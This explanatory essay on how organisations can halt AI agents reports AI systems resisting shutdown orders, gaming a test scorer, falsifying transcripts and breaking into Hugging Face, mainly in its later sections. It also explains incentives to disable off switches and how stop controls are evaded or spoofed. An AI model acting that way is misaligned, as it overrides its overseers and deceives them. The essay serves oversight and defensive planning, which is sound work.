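Forty-seven people died in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 after firefighters shut down a parked locomotive. The freight train, one of Perez's examples, was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, and its engineer had parked it for the night on a slope about seven miles uphill from the town. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the lead locomotive caught fire, the firefighters followed the railway's instructions and cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers. The air slowly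 leaked from the brakes, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards the town.

The engine that the firefighters stopped was helping to hold the parked train in place. An AI system can also be keeping something stable. If an agent adjusts a cooling system every few minutes, halting the agent leaves the valves in their last position, which may be right for the next ten minutes but dangerous by morning. Before stopping an agent, staff need to know what it is keeping stable and what will take over that work.

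### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop and gives a typical example of each. The simplest is stopping an escalator. Anyone can see that somebody is caught, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is usually safe.

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly is dangerous because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in balance. Cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Engineers commonly design the plant's separate safety system so that even a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state.

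On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so drivers, signallers and controllers have to coordinate. Where a train stops also matters. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a current British train, it alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

Stopping an AI agent can involve all of these difficulties at once. The agent may be working on something that it must finish or undo first, other systems may be waiting for its results, and the people who can halt its various parts may work for different companies. The agent may also interfere with the stop. Other AI systems are simpler, and a tool that drafts newsletters is about as easy to stop as an escalator. Perez does not mean the four kinds as a strict scale of difficulty, and real systems mix them.

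Machine builders use a narrower classification. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The standard's stop categories have rough equivalents in software, although the standard isn't about AI. Killing an agent's program outright resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish or undo its current step before shutting it down resembles category 1, and pausing it with its memory and connections intact resembles category 2.

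The right choice depends on whether a few more seconds of activity would be worse than a half-finished task. An agent sending customers' data to a stranger should be cut off immediately, but one halfway through moving customer records to a new database is usually better stopped at the end of a batch. A pause preserves the most evidence and makes it easy to resume, but the agent keeps all its access, so it is a poor choice if staff don't trust whatever is keeping the agent paused.

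### Six places to halt an agent

An agent consists of a model, a program that acts on the model's output, and the machines that run both. Perez identifies six places where somebody can interrupt the agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Prevents new instructions | Instructions already issued |
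| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | Takes a tool away from the agent | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Stops the program | A new copy of the program on another machine |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | Stops the model answering | The program, with its requests to tools already sent |
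| The processors beneath those servers | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds the computing hardware | Chips already delivered, because export controls cover their purchase and not their operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Shuts down the equipment | Everything the agent has already changed elsewhere |

The table lists the options in no required order. Halting the agent at any of the six places does not recall messages it has sent, cancel orders it has placed or reverse changes it has made to records in other systems. Cutting the power can make recovery harder, because it may corrupt the logs of what the agent did.

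A deployer usually has direct control of only the agent's connections and the server that runs its program. A halt at either place also disrupts the fewest other people, whereas a provider that shuts down the model's servers cuts off every customer who uses them. A deployer can therefore prepare its own halts at those two places, and arrange in advance how to reach the provider and the cloud company if those halts are not enough.

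Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice in interim recommendations published on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved. Formal guidance will later replace them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model. It also recommends running the agent's program, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which makes it easier to cut one off without losing the others.

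Perez's list is incomplete. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have been another way to interrupt them, but Perez added this to his account only after the incident revealed the channel. An organisation that runs several agents has to look for such shared channels in its own systems.

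### An agent that has issued 400 payments

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, issuing about ten payment instructions a minute. At two in the afternoon, a clerk notices that some suppliers have received the wrong amount. By then the agent has issued 400 instructions. Of these, 250 have settled, so the money has reached the suppliers. Another 90 are pending at the bank, which will process them at three o'clock. The remaining 60 are queued on the company's own server until the agent's program sends them.

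| What the company does | The 60 in the queue | The 90 at the bank | Payments settled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the model | The program sends them | The bank processes them | 400 |
| Revokes the program's access to the bank | They stay in the queue | The bank processes them | 340 |
| Cancels the pending payments at the bank | The program sends them | The bank drops them | 310 |
| Revokes the access, then cancels the pending payments | They stay in the queue | The bank drops them | 250 |

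Stopping the model prevents it from issuing a 401st instruction. But the queued instructions are already complete, so the program can send them without calling the model again, and every payment goes through.

Revoking the program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach the bank) holds back the 60 payments but does not cancel the 90 that the bank accepted while the credentials were valid. Cancelling the 90 without revoking the credentials may achieve even less than the table shows, because the program could treat the cancellations as errors and submit the payments again. The company should therefore revoke the credentials first. It also needs a member of staff with a separate login to the bank, because revoking the program's credentials could otherwise lock the company out before it has cancelled anything.

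Most of these payments are probably correct. If one in ten is wrong, 25 faulty payments have settled, nine are at the bank and six are in the queue. The full stop prevents 15 wrong payments and delays 135 correct ones. It makes more sense to have the bank hold or cancel all 90 payments it has, and then release or resend the 81 correct ones as people check them, than to try to pick out the nine faulty ones first. At three minutes each, checking all 90 would take one person four and a half hours, and the bank will process them within an hour.

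The company has to try to recover the 25 wrong payments that have settled by asking the suppliers for the money, deducting it from their next invoices, or seeing whether the bank can help, and it may not get all of it back. If the agent marked each invoice as paid when it issued the instruction, the company's accounts also show 150 payments that never happened, and those suppliers will go unpaid until somebody corrects the entries. The 60 instructions are still in the queue, and if an engineer restarts the program with new credentials before anyone has checked those instructions, the program will send all 60, including the six that are wrong.

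### The order of work

None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed sets out the order of steps for stopping a system. A workable order is to restrict the system, halt new actions, deal with pending ones, bring the system to a safe state, preserve the records, and verify that the stop worked.

Stopping a running system can go wrong in many ways. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined an imagined AI company whose coding agents can change its own software. They used hazard analysis methods that engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. For each command in the system, including the command to kill an agent, they worked out how it could cause harm by coming too late, too early, when it wasn't needed, or not at all. A language model generated about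 250 possible scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second model grouped them into about thirty types. The scenarios are based on the design of an imagined company, and the researchers did not estimate how likely any of them is.

Restricting the agent limits the damage while staff find out what is wrong. Carlucci and colleagues propose that whenever an agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, the company should slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. In their imagined company, which they based on AI developers' public documents, people review suspicious sessions about 30 minutes after they end. In that time, the payment agent would issue 300 more instructions at its normal speed, but only 30 if slowed to one a minute. OpenAI took a comparable step with a whole model in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, then in development,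 had reached OpenAI's most serious level of hacking ability. According to Perez, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and moved the model to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Astra's development continued. If every single action could do serious harm, though, it is better to halt the agent at once.

Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. The NCSC recommends telling an agent when it must stop and ask for approval. But it also warns, according to the technology news site DIGIT, that an agent on a long task can lose important instructions when software compresses its record of the work so far. Its advice is not to "rely on prompting alone". The dependable methods act on the agent's program instead of its model.

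Even these can fail for ordinary reasons, several of which appear on Carlucci and colleagues' list. The program may hold a temporary login that still works after somebody withdraws the permission behind it. It may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. The person in charge may shut down the wrong copy, or the right copy may have moved to another machine. The NCSC's recommendations help with some of these problems. Giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to cut off the right one. The organisation should also include every key, authorised connection and open session when it assesses the damage an agent could do, and it can then use the same list to revoke the agent's access.

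If credentials expire every 15 minutes and nobody renews them, any that staff overlook will stop working within that time. British railways once used the same principle with detonators, small charges on the rail that exploded under a passing train to warn its driver. A driver who heard the explosion and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. However, an agent with expiring credentials will also stop if the system that renews them breaks down. This is acceptable for an agent that pays suppliers, but one that controls cooling needs a backup that takes over immediately.

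An abrupt halt does the most damage when work is pending. Suppose an agent moves customer records in batches, deleting each batch from the old database before writing it to the new one. If somebody kills the program between the two steps, that batch is lost. Programs also lock files and databases to keep other programs from changing them. A program that ends suddenly may leave its locks in place, preventing the fallback from opening the files it needs. Halting an agent also doesn't remove output that is already in use elsewhere, such as code that an automatic process has installed.

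The system then has to be in a safe state, in which neither it nor the process it was running causes further harm. For the payment agent, this means the bank is holding the 90 payments, the queue is locked and staff are making urgent payments by hand. For the cooling system, it means a conventional controller is running the valves. The safe state also has to last, and at Lac-Mégantic it didn't. The train was secure only while a locomotive kept running, and the firefighters had no reason to know that. Canada's transport ministry afterwards ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended locomotives on main lines and sidings, and not to leave trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main line. With software, the most likely problem is an automatic restart. Many servers relaunch a program that has stopped, and a scheduled task may start it again at midnight,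 so staff have to disable both.

Preserving the records comes late in the order, but copying should begin as soon as the agent is restricted, because later steps can destroy evidence. Investigators will need the model version, its prompts, the credentials the agent used, and a record of every instruction it issued and when, and of who ordered each part of the stop. The copy should be stored somewhere the agent cannot write to. Without these records, the company could not tell which of its 400 payments to check.

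Staff should verify the stop from outside the system, since a "stopped" message on the screen may only mean that the command was sent. The company can compare its own log with the bank's. If 60 of the 400 instructions are still in the company's queue and the bank lists 90 as pending and 250 as settled, all 400 are accounted for. If the bank lists 253 as settled, three payments came from somewhere else. Staff can also try the old credentials to confirm that the bank refuses them, and keep watching until any nightly task would have run. A halt may work in one place without removing the cause. Hugging Face ended the July intrusion on its own systems, but OpenAI needed several more days to trace it to OpenAI's agents.

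All this assumes that the organisation can shut the agent down. Carlucci and colleagues propose three rules to protect that ability. First, the organisation must never let the agent become so entangled with other systems that it cannot safely shut the agent down or roll it back to an earlier version. Second, if this has already happened, the organisation must restore its ability to do both before the agent does any more work that matters for safety. Third, if the entanglement has already caused losses, the organisation must stop the agent by other means, such as terminating the machines it runs on, isolating the network or revoking its credentials, and redesign the system before using it again.

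The middle rule is hard to follow when an essential service relies on the agent, because suspending the agent's safety-relevant work may stop the service. A company in that position could first remove the agent's most dangerous permissions, then hand its work to the fallback piece by piece while engineers repair the shutdown mechanism.

### A hurried correction at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software failure lasting about 45 minutes cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million. Its trading system did not use AI, but the staff faced the same problem as anyone trying to correct a fast system while it is running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order against the firm.

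In the days before, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had a function that the firm had not used for years, and the new kind of order triggered it. The function should have stopped sending orders to the market once a customer's order was complete, but the part that kept count no longer worked with it. The system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

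Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also had the old function, so incoming orders began triggering it there too, and the losses grew faster.

Restoring the previous version is often the right response to a faulty update, and the staff had some reason to suspect the software they had just installed. But the old version was safe only with the old kind of order, which had since changed. An organisation that keeps an earlier AI model in case an upgrade fails faces the same risk if it has since changed the model's permissions or the format of its data. It should test the earlier model in the current system before relying on it.

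Knight could also have disconnected the system from the market before looking for the cause. That would have left customers' orders unfilled temporarily, but it would have stopped the losses from growing even if nobody knew what was wrong. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate written procedures for staff to follow in such an incident. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Stopping the system did not undo those trades, and getting out of them cost Knight the $460 million.

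### False alarms, impostors and attacks

A stop control that is open to everyone can be misused. One English train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. A needless stop of an AI system interrupts the service that relies on it, and an attacker who can trigger the stop at will can easily take the service down. According to Carlucci and colleagues, false alarms also do lasting harm by making people slower to order or obey the next stop.

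Agents can be fooled too. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave it instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges without checking who he was. An agent that obeys every stop command can therefore be unsafe.

Attackers can also disable the mechanism that is supposed to stop a system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. They found it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. If it had worked as intended, the plant would have kept running normally while the attackers controlled its emergency shutdown. The stop controls for an AI system should therefore run on separate machines and accounts from the system itself,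 so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically control the other.

Authentication, which means checking that a command comes from somebody entitled to give it, guards against the impostor. The command should go through a control system with its own login, not through the chat where the agent takes its ordinary instructions. But every check takes time, and the only person with the password may be asleep. One solution is to match the check to the harm a false command could do. Anyone on shift at the payment company might be able to pause new payments for 15 minutes, since a mistaken pause does little harm. A full shutdown could require one of several named people, and restarting the agent could require two. No stop command should be able to delete files or transfer privileges, because the stranger did most of his damage that way.

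People who use a stop control also need to see that it has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a carriage filling with smoke pulled the alarm, noticed no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers. An employee who presses a button to pause an agent and sees nothing change may likewise try something more drastic, such as pulling out a cable during a database update. A message saying which agent was paused, when, and who is now dealing with it would prevent some of this.

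An organisation should decide who can stop an agent before deploying it, according to earlier NCSC advice reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. AI developers do not always make this clear in public. Carlucci and colleagues found that the developers' published documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but don't name who holds it, although somebody may hold it internally.

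A drill shows whether the named people can stop the agent. Staff have to interrupt it in the middle of its work, because disconnecting it at a quiet moment tests only the fallback. The payment company could give a copy of its agent several hundred dummy payments and a test account at the bank, introduce a fault, and measure the time from the first alarm to the last instruction the bank accepts. If that takes 12 minutes, the agent will have issued another 120 payments. The company should repeat the drill with the night shift, and again with its main login system out of action, because the credentials for stopping the agent may depend on that system.

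Drills and reminders also make people more likely to use a stop control. In February 2026, a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

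## When components act against their controllers

Well-drilled staff with a working stop control can still struggle to control a system if something inside it works against them. A component may follow a faulty rule or pursue a goal that its controller doesn't share, or several components may cause one another to misbehave, as when agents pass each other passwords. These causes need different repairs. Retraining a model, for example, won't fix a broken sensor. But staff often have to stop the system before they know the cause.

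### A faulty rule in an airliner

MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It used the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use switches on their controls to run the same motor when they trim the aircraft, setting the stabiliser so that the nose stays where they want it. At the time, MCAS acted on a single sensor's reading, according to Flightradar24.

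On 10 March 2019 that sensor gave false readings on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The *Preliminary Report* (2019) of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, which The Independent summarised, sets out the sequence. The pilots correctly cut the power to the motor. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled their electric trim switches, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on to use the switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off at about 575 miles an hour, and all 157 people on board died.

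According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the investigators' final report named the repeated nose-down commands, triggered by the false reading, as the probable cause. Two foreign agencies agreed that MCAS contributed to the crash but considered the explanation incomplete. The American NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, blamed the sensor failure on a collision, probably with a bird. It also argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Its French counterpart, the BEA (2023), wanted a fuller analysis of what the crew did before MCAS first activated.

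Even if the NTSB is right about the procedures, the pilots had a poor stop control, because they could disconnect MCAS only by disconnecting the trim motor too. A switch that disconnected only MCAS would have left them the trim they needed. They also had little preparation, since MCAS was largely unknown until a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed a few months earlier. Regulators then ordered airlines to give pilots instructions on countering it, but did not require formal training.

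MCAS applied its rule to a false reading and could not detect the error. It had no goal that conflicted with the pilots' goals. A company that pays suppliers through an AI agent creates the same risk if its staff share the agent's bank login.

### Goals that the controller does not share

A component can also work exactly as its training shaped it and still pursue something its controller doesn't want. Economists call the human version of this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company, relies on an agent, such as an employee, to act in its interest, but the employee has interests of his own and the company can't watch everything he does. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will keep calls short, whether or not they have solved the customers' problems.

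*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an AI system, unlike an employee, starts with no interests of its own. Its goals diverge from its controller's because nobody can write down a reward that leads to the right behaviour in every situation, just as no contract can provide for every event. The usual remedies for employees therefore only partly apply to AI systems. A company can check an AI agent's work as it checks an employee's. But the threat of dismissal works on employees because they want to keep their jobs, and nobody should want an AI agent to care that much about staying switched on.

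Developers train a model by rewarding good results and adjusting it until the results improve, rather than by writing its goals directly. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the trained system may end up with a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a refund agent on past complaints, nearly all of them honest. An agent that learned to apply the refund policy and an agent that learned to please customers would make the same decisions and score equally well. The company would notice the difference only when customers started to lie. The paper also describes a more worrying possibility, in which a system recognises that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody changes its goal. With ordinary tests, developers would have trouble telling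 such a system from one that shares their goal.

Training can reinforce the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent obtained and copied the original anyway, and earned a high reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run. The model may have learned only a habit that earned reward, not a deeper goal, but the practical problem is much the same for a controller who wants honest work.

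### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

An agent has a reason to avoid being switched off if it expects to get more of its task done by staying on, even if it doesn't value its own survival. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how an agent might learn to avoid shutdown from experience. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns a higher reward. When it rains, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Suppose fetching earns 10 points and sorting earns 6, but rain cuts short half the fetching trips before they earn anything. Fetching then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to teach it that.

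Some learning methods avoid this distortion. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, these methods can learn the best behaviour as if the interruptions had never happened, provided there are limits on how often people interrupt. The result covers what an agent learns from being stopped, but not whether an agent that already understands its off switch would try to disable it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley addressed that question in a 2024 paper, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates and criticises. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it has the opposite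 preference.

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 2, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. Its expected value is 7.6 if it leaves the button alone and 9.2 if it can cut that chance to 10%, so it interferes. It would leave the button alone only if it were indifferent between finishing and being shut down, and it is hard to make such an agent good at finishing tasks. Perez notes the same tension in Thornley's other theorems, where patience, a useful quality in an agent, can strengthen the incentive to interfere.

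Five of the six assumptions are fairly standard in theories of rational choice, though philosophers dispute some of them. The other is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If this agent lost 2 points for tampering, it would leave the button alone, because it gains only 1.6 from tampering. But if finishing the task were worth 100, it would gain 19.6, and the penalty would no longer deter it.

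*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore sets a stricter requirement, that blocking an ordered shutdown must always be worse for the agent than allowing it. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of value can guarantee this, because the penalty for blocking a shutdown would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer must instead rank the stop command above every other objective. That works only if the surroundings can tolerate a sudden stop, so the designer still has to find a safe state.

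Thorstad doubts that these arguments show as much as people think. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a goal that favours staying on may not outweigh the rest. His dog would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when he asks. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions make agents perform worse, so it matters how large the problem is. He is mainly concerned with arguments about human extinction. An organisation faces a more modest question, for which Thornley's result gives a good reason not to rely on the agent's willingness to stop.

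### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how an agent could have a reason to leave its off switch enabled. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is, but the robot does not.

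- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a human who makes no mistakes, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 6.

The robot does best by deferring because the human's decision provides information it lacks. It would have no reason to accept a switch that was triggered at random, since that would provide no such information.

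Real people make mistakes. If the human blocks a good action or allows a bad one at rate *e*, the good action contributes 6(1 − *e*) and the bad one −4*e*, so deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. Deferring beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.4. In general, when gains and losses are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| How sure the robot is that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time |
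|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the robot would bypass the human. That may be reasonable if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But suppose the robot is 99% sure and only 60% of such actions are good. It expects to gain 0.4 by acting at once but loses 3.5, the difference between the two values in the first row. This is why an overconfident agent is dangerous even when it means well.

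Making the robot less sure of itself isn't a complete answer either. If it is too uncertain, it keeps asking the human and gets little done, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance uncertainty against getting things done. In the original game, the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch first and decide afterwards what was best.

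In the published game, switching the robot off does no harm. Assuming that a shutdown does harm goes beyond the paper, but it fits the systems that organisations depend on. Suppose a stop disrupts a service and does 12 points of harm. A human who sees that the action is worth −10 will now let it go ahead, because stopping it would be worse. The human never presses the switch, so deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The human then has no more control over a perfectly obedient robot than over one that has disabled its switch.

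| Harm done by a stop | What an error-free human does about the bad action | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | 6 |
| 3 | Stops it | 4.8 |
| 9 | Stops it | 2.4 |
| 12 | Lets it go ahead | 2 |

A fallback that cut the harm from 12 to 3 would make the switch useful again, without any change to the robot.

### How often agents ignore a stop, and whom they obey

In some experiments, leading models continued a task after a shutdown was announced, but the settings were artificial and, as Thorstad notes, clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance. Resistance is less common in realistic tests and rare among recorded real-world incidents. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) reports the largest of these realistic tests. The team took recordings of agents at work, inserted an order to stop at various points, and noted how a model replied.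 The model could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its trusted operator.

Across 63,000 trials, seven models failed to comply in an average of 0.8% of those based on software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' recorded conversations. The last figure may be the most useful, because independent AI judges found those trials harder to recognise as tests.

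Some of these failures look more like confusion than defiance. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the formal response for postponing. Some models treated a warning that their budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry and finish. In other cases the model prioritised its task even after confirming that the order was genuine. On the software repairs and command-line tasks, most of the models that failed to stop kept working without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

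Signatures made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also ran the software repairs and command-line tasks with unsigned stop orders, which arrived as plain text from an unknown sender. In another 32 runs per model, they planted a false stop order in the data the agent was reading, and the right response was to ignore it. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not obey a genuine stop, with signatures | Did not obey a genuine stop, without signatures | Obeyed a false stop, without signatures |
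|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the most obedient models were mostly also the easiest to fool. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 impostors, though it looks safe if you count only the genuine orders it obeyed. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders, perhaps because it had no way to tell them from false ones. A model trained to obey every stop command will do well on a simple shutdown test, but it will also let anyone who can send it text stop the service.

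These are still tests of single replies. No service depended on the answer, and the trials don't show whether a second order would have worked. Even at the 1.4% rate, an organisation that told 1,000 agents to stop would have about 14 still running.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working alone broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym and had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

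METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

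The agents were trying to get a better test score. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

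The problem began with learned goals, and communication between agents made it much worse. Agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. METR estimates that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because it considered an action against Hugging Face unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and went ahead. Other agents refused to join, and some tried to prevent the transfer of private data. The group had a rough chain of command, but it did not lead back to any person, and agents sometimes ignored even each other's requests to pause.

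Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff also found that they couldn't rely on commercial AI models to analyse the attack, because the models' safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. They used an open-weight model on the company's own machines instead, and Hugging Face now advises others to have one tested and ready before they need it.

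OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident. So for at least four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but couldn't switch off the agents, while OpenAI, which could, didn't know they were responsible.

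OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents were using to communicate, which wiped the board as a side effect. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day. The research model had been trained while the first board existed, so wiping it may not have removed the model's habit of using one.

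Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it still needed nine days to stop everything:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | The hacking test, 311 software stores that the agents had used for messages, and 22 administrator accounts that they had created |
| By 23 July | All reported work with the research model and its close relatives |
| 25 July | All training and use of the model and of others derived from it |
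| 29 July | One more version, which staff had found still running at low volume |

On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the first agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the first agents' runs would therefore not have been enough, and staff had to look for shared messages, accounts and stored credentials as well as running agents. The agents' own records could also have misled an investigator. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in the hope of fooling the scorer.

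METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not explain why many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so it would be wrong to assume that somebody had noticed and stopped them.

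OpenAI now thinks that its latest monitoring software, which reads an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that software after studying the incident, so it should do well on this case. A more useful test would be an incident the software's designers haven't seen.

### Does being indispensable give a component leverage?

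The cases support a limited version of the claim that an essential component has power over the people who depend on it. The component need not be aware of this power. The Ethiopian pilots did not need MCAS, but they restored power to it because they needed the motor it shared with them. A harmful component can be protected in this way when cutting it off would also cut off something essential.

In the extended off-switch game, the component is protected from shutdown only while its faults do less harm than shutting it down would. When shutdown does 12 points of harm, the human tolerates an action that does 10 but would stop one that did 20. If the 10-point harm recurs every day, two days of it are worse than a single shutdown.

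Claude was about as indispensable to the Pentagon as a product can be, but this delayed its removal by only about seven months and did not get Anthropic's terms accepted. There is no sign that the model did anything to stay, so any leverage belonged to Anthropic and to the staff who liked the tool. The pressure on OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o likewise came from its users.

By contrast, the research model behind the Hugging Face attack had almost no such protection, despite being far more dangerous. It had no customers, so once OpenAI had identified it, shutting it down delayed research, which was expensive, but didn't interrupt anybody's service.

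A more capable system might deliberately exploit an organisation's dependence on it, for instance by discouraging users from keeping a fallback. None of these cases shows an AI system doing that. But an organisation doesn't have to decide how likely this is, because a tested fallback reduces the leverage whether or not anything is trying to exploit it.

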